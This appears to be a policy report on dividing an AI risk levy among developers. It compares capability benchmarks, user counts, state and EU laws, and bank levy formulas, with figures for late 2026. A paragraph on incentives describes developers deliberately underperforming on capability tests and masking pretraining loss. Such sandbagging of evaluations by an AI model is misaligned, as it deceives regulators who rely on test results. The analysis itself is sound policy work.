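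3. Apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability.
4. Use the resulting weights to score any model, including new ones.
5. Compare the score with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator.

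A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on four benchmarks, minus 5.25. Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, answered 73.5%, 43.9%, 47.6% and 90.2% of the questions correctly. The formula gives it a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 if the weights aren't rounded. Eight models scored higher, led by o3-mini at 3.11, while Mistral Large fell just short of the threshold at 0.94. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o only for illustration and thought a stronger model would be a more realistic reference by July 2025. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, which brings back the moving target problem that Hacker and colleagues describe.

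The single score captured 69% of the variation in the standardised results, so two models with the same score can still have different strengths. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would be of little use for assessing biological capabilities. Estimates of a developer's share of the risk from cyberattacks should therefore use different tests from estimates of its share of the risk from pathogens.

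The ranking is fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark reversed the order of only 3% to 4% of pairs of models, and removing two reversed 6% to 10%. But these checks cover only the order of the models, while a calculation of shares also depends on the gaps between their scores. Individual scores can also be badly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer.

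Developers might deliberately score badly on capability tests if a high score cost them money. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the risk of damage to a company's reputation to discourage this. They would also ban training on the test questions and let a regulator's result override the company's if the regulator got substantially better performance using the same method. A levy based on capability would strengthen the incentive to score badly, so the regulator would probably need to run the tests from the start.

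### Public indexes and private models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a broader measure based on nearly 40 benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues' method needs results for every model on the same benchmarks, apart from a few gaps that can be filled statistically, whereas Epoch AI's index can compare models that have never been evaluated on the same benchmark. It estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on a benchmark that other capable models do poorly on. If one model has been evaluated on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them.

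This linking allows comparisons over many years, although most benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models within one to three years. The index's 90% interval runs from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and from 145.3 to 148.5 for its successor o3, so o3's lead is probably real. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their shares look too large.

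Public indexes have a more basic limitation for measuring frontier capability, because outsiders can't test a model that only its developer can use. Epoch AI could score A and B but not C. Developers can fill the gap by publishing their own results. In December 2026 Anthropic released internal scores for three unreleased models, and the November model was well ahead of the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

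In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes pretraining loss as a simpler common measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so a lower loss is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomes the proposal but objects that the measure misses everything a model learns during reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

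Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model and a common proxy in law, can also be misleading. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### Why a capability score can't be divided

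Dividing a developer's users by all users gives its share of users, but the same division makes no sense for capability scores. In the example from Hobbhahn and colleagues, a score of zero means average among the 33 models, not harmless. Llama 3.1 70B scored −0.02. If it, GPT-4o and o3-mini were the only three models, this division would make Llama's share of the risk about −0.6%.

Leaving out negative scores doesn't solve the problem. If the formula were applied only to GPT-4o and o3-mini, o3-mini's share of the risk would be 76%. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version that averages the benchmark results with roughly equal weights and always gives a number between 0 and 1. With the same test results, GPT-4o scores 0.64 and o3-mini 0.84 on this version, so o3-mini's share would be 57%.

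Epoch AI's index has the same weakness. Its zero point is only a convention, like that of the Celsius scale. Shares proportional to the models' scores are 49% for o1 and 51% for o3. If Epoch AI had set zero 140 points higher, the ranking and the gaps between the models would be the same, but the shares would be 27% for o1 and 73% for o3.

Task length seems easier to divide because hours have a real zero, but a threefold difference in hours can look small on an index. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reports that the task length of the best models has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If both trends held at the same time, each doubling would equal about 8 points, and C's lead over A would be about 13 points, less than a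 tenth of o3's score. These figures are rough because the trends cover different periods. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, converts more carefully between the two kinds of measure, but neither kind measures harm.

### Converting ability into expected harm

What is missing is a rule that converts ability into expected harm. If f(h) is the expected harm from a model that can complete h-hour tasks, A's share is:

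A's share = f(8) / (f(8) + f(16) + f(24))

The choice of f can change the result completely:

| Assumption about expected harm | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to task length | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Proportional to the square of task length | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| Proportional to the cube of task length | 3% | 22% | 75% |
| None up to 12 hours, then proportional to the hours above 12 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
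| None up to 12 hours, then equal for all models | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Under the $1 billion levy, A's bill would fall from about $167 million to $28 million if harm were proportional to the cube, and to zero if harm had a threshold at 12 hours, even though A's model is the same in every case.

A plausible attack could produce the cube. Suppose an attacker has to complete three separate steps with a model's help, and the chance of completing each step is 20% with A's model, 40% with B's and 60% with C's. The chance of completing all three is then 0.8%, 6.4% and 21.6%. These figures are in the same proportions as the cubes, so the shares are again 3%, 22% and 75%. If the model helps with only one step, and the other two depend on laboratory skill or materials, the shares return to 17%, 33% and 50%. The right exponent therefore depends on how much of the attack the model can help with.

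A threshold suits a harm that is impossible without one particular ability, but abilities rarely appear all at once. METR's task length is the length at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model rated at 8 hours will still complete some 12-hour tasks. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. On a 12-hour task, A's model would succeed 40% of the time, B's 57% and C's 67%. Dividing expected harm in those proportions gives A a 24% share, whereas the threshold gives it none. If an attacker could make five independent attempts, A's model would succeed at least once 92% of the time, and each developer's share would be close to a third.

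Experiments could provide better evidence for choosing a conversion. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do at a task with and without a model's help. METR notes that Anthropic ran such trials with novices when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Suppose a trial found that 1% of novices completed a dangerous procedure without AI, 2% with A's model, 4% with B's and 10% with C's. The models would have added 1, 3 and 9 percentage points, giving shares of 8%, 23% and 69%.

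Trials can't safely include the most dangerous steps, and we can infer little about hacking from a result in biology. Still, trials seem the best basis for a conversion because they measure something much closer to harm than a test score does. Without such evidence, it is more honest to give a range than a single figure. On the assumptions in the table, A's share is between 0% and 17%.

### Safeguards

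The main objection to using capability alone is that a very capable model with good safeguards can be safer than a weaker model without them. In a study also written for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyberattack. He proposes a "dual trigger" for deciding which models the EU should treat as posing systemic risk. Regulators would consider both a model's general capability and its results on safety benchmarks, which test whether it produces dangerous output or behaves harmfully.

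To limit costs, every model would first undergo cheap capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold would then undergo more expensive tests for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. So would models intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, regardless of capability. That exception allows for integration, since it depends on where people will use a model.

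Vanschoren does not calculate risk shares, but a simple extension is to multiply each developer's expected harm without safeguards by the fraction of harm its safeguards fail to stop. Suppose harm is proportional to task length, and safeguards fail in 10% of cases at A and C but only 1% at B. B's share drops from 33% to 5%, while A's rises to 24% and C's to 71%. Such differences in failure rates are realistic, since many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a set of safety tests that Vanschoren discusses.

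A failure rate on a test is a poor estimate of the failure rate against a determined attacker. Vanschoren accepts that experts may get around fixed benchmarks, and describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. The study also lists METR's task length among the measures relevant to loss of control. Using it as both the capability score and a safety result would count the same ability twice.

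Safeguards also protect against only some dangers. A filter on a public chatbot does nothing if a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter, or if the model causes harm during training. Someone who favors measuring risk by capability can therefore argue that capability shows how much is at stake if safeguards fail. That is useful for deciding how well a developer should protect its model, but expected harm also depends on how likely the safeguards are to fail. If the measure ignored safeguards, B would get no credit for cutting its failures from 10% to 1%.

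## How laws and levies combine size and capability

Most laws on advanced AI combine a measure of a developer's size with a measure of what its models can do, because user counts leave out unreleased models and capability scores don't measure how many people and institutions depend on a model. Lawmakers combine the two in several ways, but only to decide which companies or models a law covers. Dividing a total, such as a levy, among companies takes further steps, which bank regulators have already had to work out.

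### Requiring both

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, puts its main duties on companies that pass two tests. The definitions are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The revenue test makes a considerable difference to what a company has to do:

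| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model at release | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments at release | No | Yes |
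| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The duty on internal use matters for developer C, whose model has no outside users. If C and its affiliates earn more than $500 million, from AI or anything else, C has to assess the dangers of using the model internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months. If C is a start-up living on investors' money, the model is just as dangerous, but C has few duties under the law until it releases the model, beyond reporting incidents and avoiding misleading statements.

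In *More on SB 53*, written while the bill was still before the legislature, technology policy analyst Neil Chilson argued that an exemption based on revenue makes little sense in a law about dangerous capabilities. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. Chilson adds that the test counts all of a company's revenue. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would face the full set of duties if it trained its own frontier model, but none if it licensed someone else's. He expects this to change few decisions, because most such companies would license a model anyway.

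The usual reply, which Chilson grants has some force, is that compliance is expensive. Imposing that cost on every developer might protect established companies from new rivals. The legislature's findings support this reading. They describe a need to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the law's instructions for later reviews describe large frontier developers as "well-resourced". The revenue test therefore seems to measure a company's resources more than its reach.

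That is a good reason to give a small company lighter duties, but it doesn't reduce the company's share of the risk. A start-up that can't afford a safety team may even create more risk than a larger company would with the same model. The legislature partly acknowledges this in its findings, where it accepts that models that are behind the frontier or come from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law.

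The computing test also has a weakness, since some of the best Claude models may have been trained with too little computing to count as "frontier models" under the law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after, considering how simple a test is to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result.

SB 53 also limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that slowly shifted the opinions of millions of users would fall outside that definition, no matter how large its developer was.

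The original version of New York's RAISE Act counted a developer as large if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. Lawmakers then replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The change aligned the two states' laws, but a developer that has spent $2 billion on computing for frontier models and has no revenue would no longer count as large.

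The amended RAISE Act does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Hosting Claude on Bedrock would not by itself bring Amazon under the Act, even if thousands of businesses depended on the service.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Like the RAISE Act, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike the other two laws, it also requires large frontier developers to pay for an annual independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would also base duties on a developer's size, according to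 Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

### Accepting either

A general-purpose model can enter the EU AI Act's "systemic risk" category in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of April 2026, before the EU amended parts of the Act that summer. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

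Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for that decision. Five mainly concern the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The other two concern reach. The Commission must consider how many registered end users the model has and whether it has a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

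A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in the category, while a model with 10,000 business users has met only one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to include it. Recital 111, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, treats capability and reach more equally, since it would include any model with either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. But the Act's binding definition of systemic risk refers to high-impact capabilities, wording that Hacker and colleagues criticise, so a popular model well behind the frontier might not qualify.

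The European Commission also puts capability first in its statements. In August 2026 its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* described the category as covering "the most advanced" general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Under the Commission's separate guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a model's autonomy and use of tools are factors that can decide whether it belongs in the category. It is unclear whether the Commission has ever designated a model because of its reach alone.

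C's model is the most capable of the three, but it falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model while C uses it only for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Accepting either test therefore does not guarantee that the Act covers C. California's law requires more before it applies, but it can cover internal use that the European definition excludes.

The European system accounts for size through its fines. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If developer A has revenue of $10 billion and developer B has $30 billion, the maximum fines are $300 million for A and $900 million for B, although A has nine times as many users. New York caps penalties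 at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whatever the company's size.

### A separate law for reach

The EU regulates reach more directly through its Digital Services Act. The Act's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, regardless of how capable their technology is. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must then assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, children, users' mental health and public security.

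OpenAI reported 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, a fraction of the chatbot's EU users. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate search from ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but they expect such questions to be settled only as supervision proceeds.

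Counting only search users instead of all users hardly matters for a threshold once a service has passed 45 million, but it could change shares a great deal. If only 300 million of A's 900 million users searched the web, and A reported only those, its share by users would fall from 90% to 75%.

Designation also brings independent audits and gives approved researchers a right to request data for studying systemic risks. That could help estimate risk shares, because a count of users does not measure the harm per user.

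The user threshold in the Digital Services Act doesn't capture most of B's importance. A would pass it if 5% of its users were in the EU, provided its service qualified as a platform or search engine, while B would need 45% of its users to be there. The 80 hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on B's model would add almost nothing to its user count. The EU therefore has one law aimed mainly at capability and another aimed at consumer reach, and neither measures integration very well.

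### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base a law's coverage on the company instead of the model. Their example is a law for any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

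One of their reasons is that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1 performed better when it had more time to work on a question, so part of its ability came from computing used after training. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computing used for failed training runs or for producing synthetic training data, and companies could use any such rule to stay just below the threshold.

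If a law referred directly to dangerous abilities, companies would have a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public still depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks.

They also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge but not the agent's skill. Together the two could be more dangerous than either alone. This is a problem for using frontier capability to measure risk shares, because a test of the company's best model would miss the weaker model's knowledge.

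Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI mainly to banking, and they think it is closer to banking than to pharmaceuticals. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution instead, because a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails. A model used by hundreds of millions of people constantly faces new attacks, and its safety depends on how well the company keeps monitoring it.

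A spending test would also be easier for lawmakers to maintain, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. It would spare smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies are developing frontier AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the objection that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few companies involved the split would be obvious. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to how the law should deal with those developers, although they think the largest ones would still need rules of their own.

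The approaches differ greatly in how they treat C. Suppose all three developers have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A and B sell their models in the EU, while C has no revenue and uses its model only for research.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duties for large developers | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk category | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
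| Digital Services Act's strictest duties | If 5% of users are in the EU | If 45% of users are in the EU | Not covered |
| $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Research spending could also be a basis for shares, though Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose this. It has a real zero, unlike a capability score, and companies already record it. If A and C each spent $5 billion and B spent $10 billion, their shares would be 25%, 25% and 50%. But spending measures effort, and an efficient developer can build a dangerous model cheaply. If C built the same model for half the money, its share would drop from 25% to 14% while the danger stayed the same.

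### From coverage to shares

A law that covers A and B has no need to determine which of them creates more risk. Still, each way of combining two tests has a counterpart for combining two shares. Requiring both tests is like giving each developer the lower of its two shares, because a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on the other. Accepting either test is like giving it the higher share. Separate laws are like taking the average, as if a $1 billion levy collected $500 million by users and $500 million by task length. The results have to be rescaled so that they sum to one:

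| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two shares | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Higher of the two shares | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Average of the two shares | 53% | 22% | 25% |

C's bill is zero under the first rule and almost $290 million under the second. With averaging, bills also depend on how much of the levy is based on each measure. If the levy collected $800 million based on users and $200 million based on task length, C would pay $100 million instead of $250 million.

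New York's RAISE Act contains a small levy of this general kind. The state's Department of Financial Services will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the law, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, but the provision doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to. The department will need a formula soon, because large developers have to register by 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

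Suppose oversight costs $10 million a year, and C is a large developer because it belongs to a group that earns $10 billion from other products. Splitting the bill equally would cost each company about $3.3 million. Splitting it by total revenue would cost A and C $2 million each and B $6 million. Splitting it by number of users would cost A $9 million, B $1 million and C nothing.

The department already divides the cost of supervising cryptocurrency companies based on the value of the currency they hold for customers and the number of transactions they carry out in New York, sorting companies into small, medium and large categories on each measure, as CryptoSlate explains. Both measures reflect volume, which may be reasonable for supervision costs because a busy company takes longer to inspect. A levy for catastrophic risk would also have to reflect how dangerous each company's activity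 is.

### How European banks pay for size and risk

The EU's Single Resolution Fund was built to do both. The fund helps to wind down failing banks in the euro area without a public bailout, and banks filled it with yearly payments between 2016 and 2023. The formula comes from a Commission regulation of 2015, Delegated Regulation 2015/63. A bank's size, for this purpose, is its total liabilities minus its own capital and minus the deposits that deposit insurance already protects. The authorities multiply that amount by a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. The multiplier depends on such things as how much capital the bank holds against its risks, how stable its funding is and how important it is to the financial system. Each bank then pays in proportion to the result:

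Bank's payment = total to collect × (its size × its multiplier) / (sum of size × multiplier for all banks)

The smallest banks pay a flat amount instead, which spares them the calculation.

Because the multiplier has a narrow range, size affects the levy more than risk does. The riskiest bank pays at most 1.875 times as much as the safest bank of the same size. If AI developers paid under the same formula, with size measured in users, A might get the lowest multiplier and B the highest. A's 900 million users would then count as 720 million and B's 100 million as 150 million, so A would pay 83% of the levy and B 17%, compared with 90% and 10% by users alone.

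A narrow range makes sense when the risk score is uncertain, because a mistake in the score can't change anyone's bill very much. It makes less sense if the real differences in risk are large. If good evidence showed that B's model was nine times as dangerous per user as A's, B would account for half the risk but still pay only 17% of the levy.

Multipliers can also reward precautions. In June 2026, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed incentives that would reduce large banks' yearly assessments, as Seay (2026) reports for S&P Global. An AI levy could offer similar reductions to developers whose safeguards have held up under outside testing.

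### Multiplying users by task length

Without limits on the multiplier, the formula just multiplies reach by capability, as the disaster researchers multiply hazard by exposure. If task length is the measure of capability, A scores 900 million × 8, or 7.2 billion, B scores 100 million × 16, or 1.6 billion, and C scores zero. A's share is then 82%, B's is 18% and C's is 0%.

This rule is reasonable if every user creates a small, independent chance of harm and that chance grows in proportion to task length. If harm instead grows with the cube of task length, as in an attack with three steps that all need the model's help, B does much worse. If one successful attacker is enough, each additional user adds less risk than the one before, so something like the square root of the number of users may fit better.

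| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users × task length | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Users × cube of task length | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Square root of users × task length | 60% | 40% | 0% |

None of these changes helps with C. Counting C's own staff as users barely helps either, because with 2,000 employees using the model, C's share would be about 0.0005%.

A zero is harmless in the bank formula because a bank with no liabilities has no creditors to protect if it fails. Multiplying reach by capability would also give zero for an AI model with no customers, but such a model can still harm outsiders, as in the Hugging Face breach. Thieves might also steal the model, or the company might use it to build the next one.

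A simple repair is to give every developer some exposure that doesn't depend on customers. Let k be the number of outside users who would create as much risk as the developer's own possession and use of the model. Each developer's score is then (users + k) × task length. The shares, rounded to the nearest percentage point, depend heavily on k:

| Value of k | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
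| 10 million | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 100 million | 59% | 24% | 18% |
| 1 billion | 27% | 31% | 42% |

At k = 1 billion, the ranking reverses the ranking by users. Nobody has measured k, and it probably differs between developers, since a company with strong security and close monitoring creates less risk by holding the same model. It would also differ between kinds of harm. For political bias, k is close to zero, because a model that nobody outside the company uses can't shift public opinion, but for theft of the model it could be very large.

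Multiplying users by frontier capability also overstates a developer's share when the developer keeps its best model to itself and sells a weaker one. Suppose A's customers still use the 8-hour model, but A has a 32-hour model that only its staff can use. Multiplying A's 900 million users by 32 raises its share to 95%, as if they all had the unreleased model. A more accurate formula multiplies users by the task length of the model they actually use, and k by the task length of the developer's best model. With k at 100 million, A's share is then 65%, B's is 20% and C's is 15%.

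## How differently the two measures rank today's developers

Anthropic has the highest-scoring public model, but OpenAI and Google have several times as many users. Ranking real companies is harder than ranking developers A, B and C because comparable figures for users, and especially for AI revenue, are scarce.

### The figures for late 2026

Most of the user counts, including the ChatGPT figure from DoNews, come from the companies themselves. Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collects figures for Meta, xAI and Anthropic. Meta last gave a total for its assistant, Meta AI, in May 2025. The number for xAI's Grok comes from SpaceX's stock-market filing, which doesn't explain how the company counts people who use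 Grok inside the social network X. Anthropic publishes no count, so its entry is an estimate by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use.

The capability scores come from the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which launched version 5 in October. The index combines nine sets of tests and weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 for Anthropic's best public model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a score of 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than a predecessor that scored 57, which implies a score of 62.

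The October results give only an upper limit of 50 for Meta, xAI and Alibaba, because Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and a Google model came next with 50. Meta also has a lower limit of 36, which its small model Muse Ember scored in November.

In the table, a dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.

| Developer | Users | AI revenue, third quarter | Business use | Best public model | Stronger unreleased model |
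|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly (December) | — | Over 9 million paying business users (February) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | No comparable score |
| Anthropic | 245 million monthly (May, estimate) | $17 billion | Over 1,000 customers worth $1 million a year (June) | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Yes |
| Google | 1 billion monthly (October) | Not separate from other cloud revenue | 32 billion API tokens a minute (October) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 60 | — |
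| Meta | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | — | — | Between 36 and 50 | — |
| xAI/SpaceX | 117 million monthly (March) | — | — | 50 at most (October) | — |
| Microsoft | — | — | Sells Anthropic's models | — | — |
| Moonshot | — | — | — | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | — |
| DeepSeek | — | — | — | V4.1 Flash, 32 | — |
| Alibaba | — | — | — | 50 at most (October) | — |
| Safe Superintelligence | — | — | — | — | — |

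The last company is the closest real match for developer C. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a plan to release no product before building a safe superintelligent system, so its row is empty.

The figures for business use are weak evidence of integration. Anthropic's figures come from PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, and Google's figure counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. None of these figures measures how many institutions depend on a developer's model.

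### Shares of users

Five developers have a user count of some kind. Sensor Tower's May 2026 estimates cover only three of them but use the same method for each, so they make a fairer comparison.

| Developer | Latest count | Share | Sensor Tower, May | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion | 34% | 1.1 billion | 55% |
| Google | 1 billion | 28% | 662 million | 33% |
| Meta | 1 billion | 28% | — | — |
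| Anthropic | 245 million | 7% | 245 million | 12% |
| xAI | 117 million | 3% | — | — |

Both sets of shares are too high, because other developers have users too. The latest counts also mix weekly and monthly users, which lowers OpenAI's share, since anyone who opens ChatGPT every other week may be missing from its total. Google and Meta benefit from putting their assistants into products that billions of people already used. In May, Google announced 900 million users for Gemini, 36% more than Sensor Tower's estimate for the same month.

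### What the revenue figures allow

The table has only one usable revenue figure, Anthropic's $17 billion for the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) takes it from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to next year. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) gives $30.71 billion for Google Cloud, but that includes ordinary data storage and computing as well as AI.

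Exact revenue shares therefore can't be calculated, but the figures do set a limit. Anthropic has 12% of users on Sensor Tower's count. Its share of AI revenue among the same three companies would be that low only if OpenAI and Google together earned about $122 billion from AI in a quarter. Even if all of Google Cloud's revenue counted as AI revenue, OpenAI would have to earn the other $92 billion, almost three-quarters of the quarterly revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

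Anthropic's share by revenue is thus almost certainly larger than its share by users. If OpenAI earned the same $17 billion and all of Google Cloud's revenue counted, Anthropic's share would be 26%. The OpenAI figure is only illustrative, but it may be close. Fortune (2026) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it quite likely that his company's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year.

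The argument depends on what counts as AI revenue. Google earned another $63 billion from search and related products, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with the growth in searches. If all $63 billion counted, Anthropic's share could fall back to about 12% or 13%.

### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual formula, Spearman's, takes the difference between each developer's two ranks, squares it and adds up the results:

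Correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of developers. Five have enough data for an attempt:

| Developer | Rank by users | Rank by capability | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/120, or 0.4. But Meta may have more users than Google by now, and xAI's best model may score higher than Meta's. If both are true, the correlation is 0. The calculation also assumes that neither company has overtaken Google's model since October.

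A correlation between 0 and 0.4 is weak, and with five companies it proves very little. Shuffling one of the rankings at random would produce a correlation of 0.4 or higher about a quarter of the time.

Nearly all the disagreement between the two measures comes from Anthropic. The other four companies are in the same order on both, at least in the arrangement above. That fits the view of Hacker and colleagues that the most capable models tend to be the most widely used, though Anthropic is a large exception.

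### Near-ties in capability, wide gaps in reach

The three leading models score 65, 62 and 60, so the first is 8% ahead of the third. Their developers' user counts differ much more. ChatGPT has about 4.5 times as many users as Claude by Sensor Tower's estimates, and ten times as many as Grok by the companies' own figures.

The difference matters a great deal for a levy. Suppose the three leading companies had to pay $1 billion between them. Index scores don't measure harm, so dividing the bill by them is only a way to show how close they are:

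| Developer | Bill by users | Bill by index score | Bill if only a score above 62 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $548 million | $332 million | $0 |
| Google | $330 million | $321 million | $0 |
| Anthropic | $122 million | $348 million | $1 billion |

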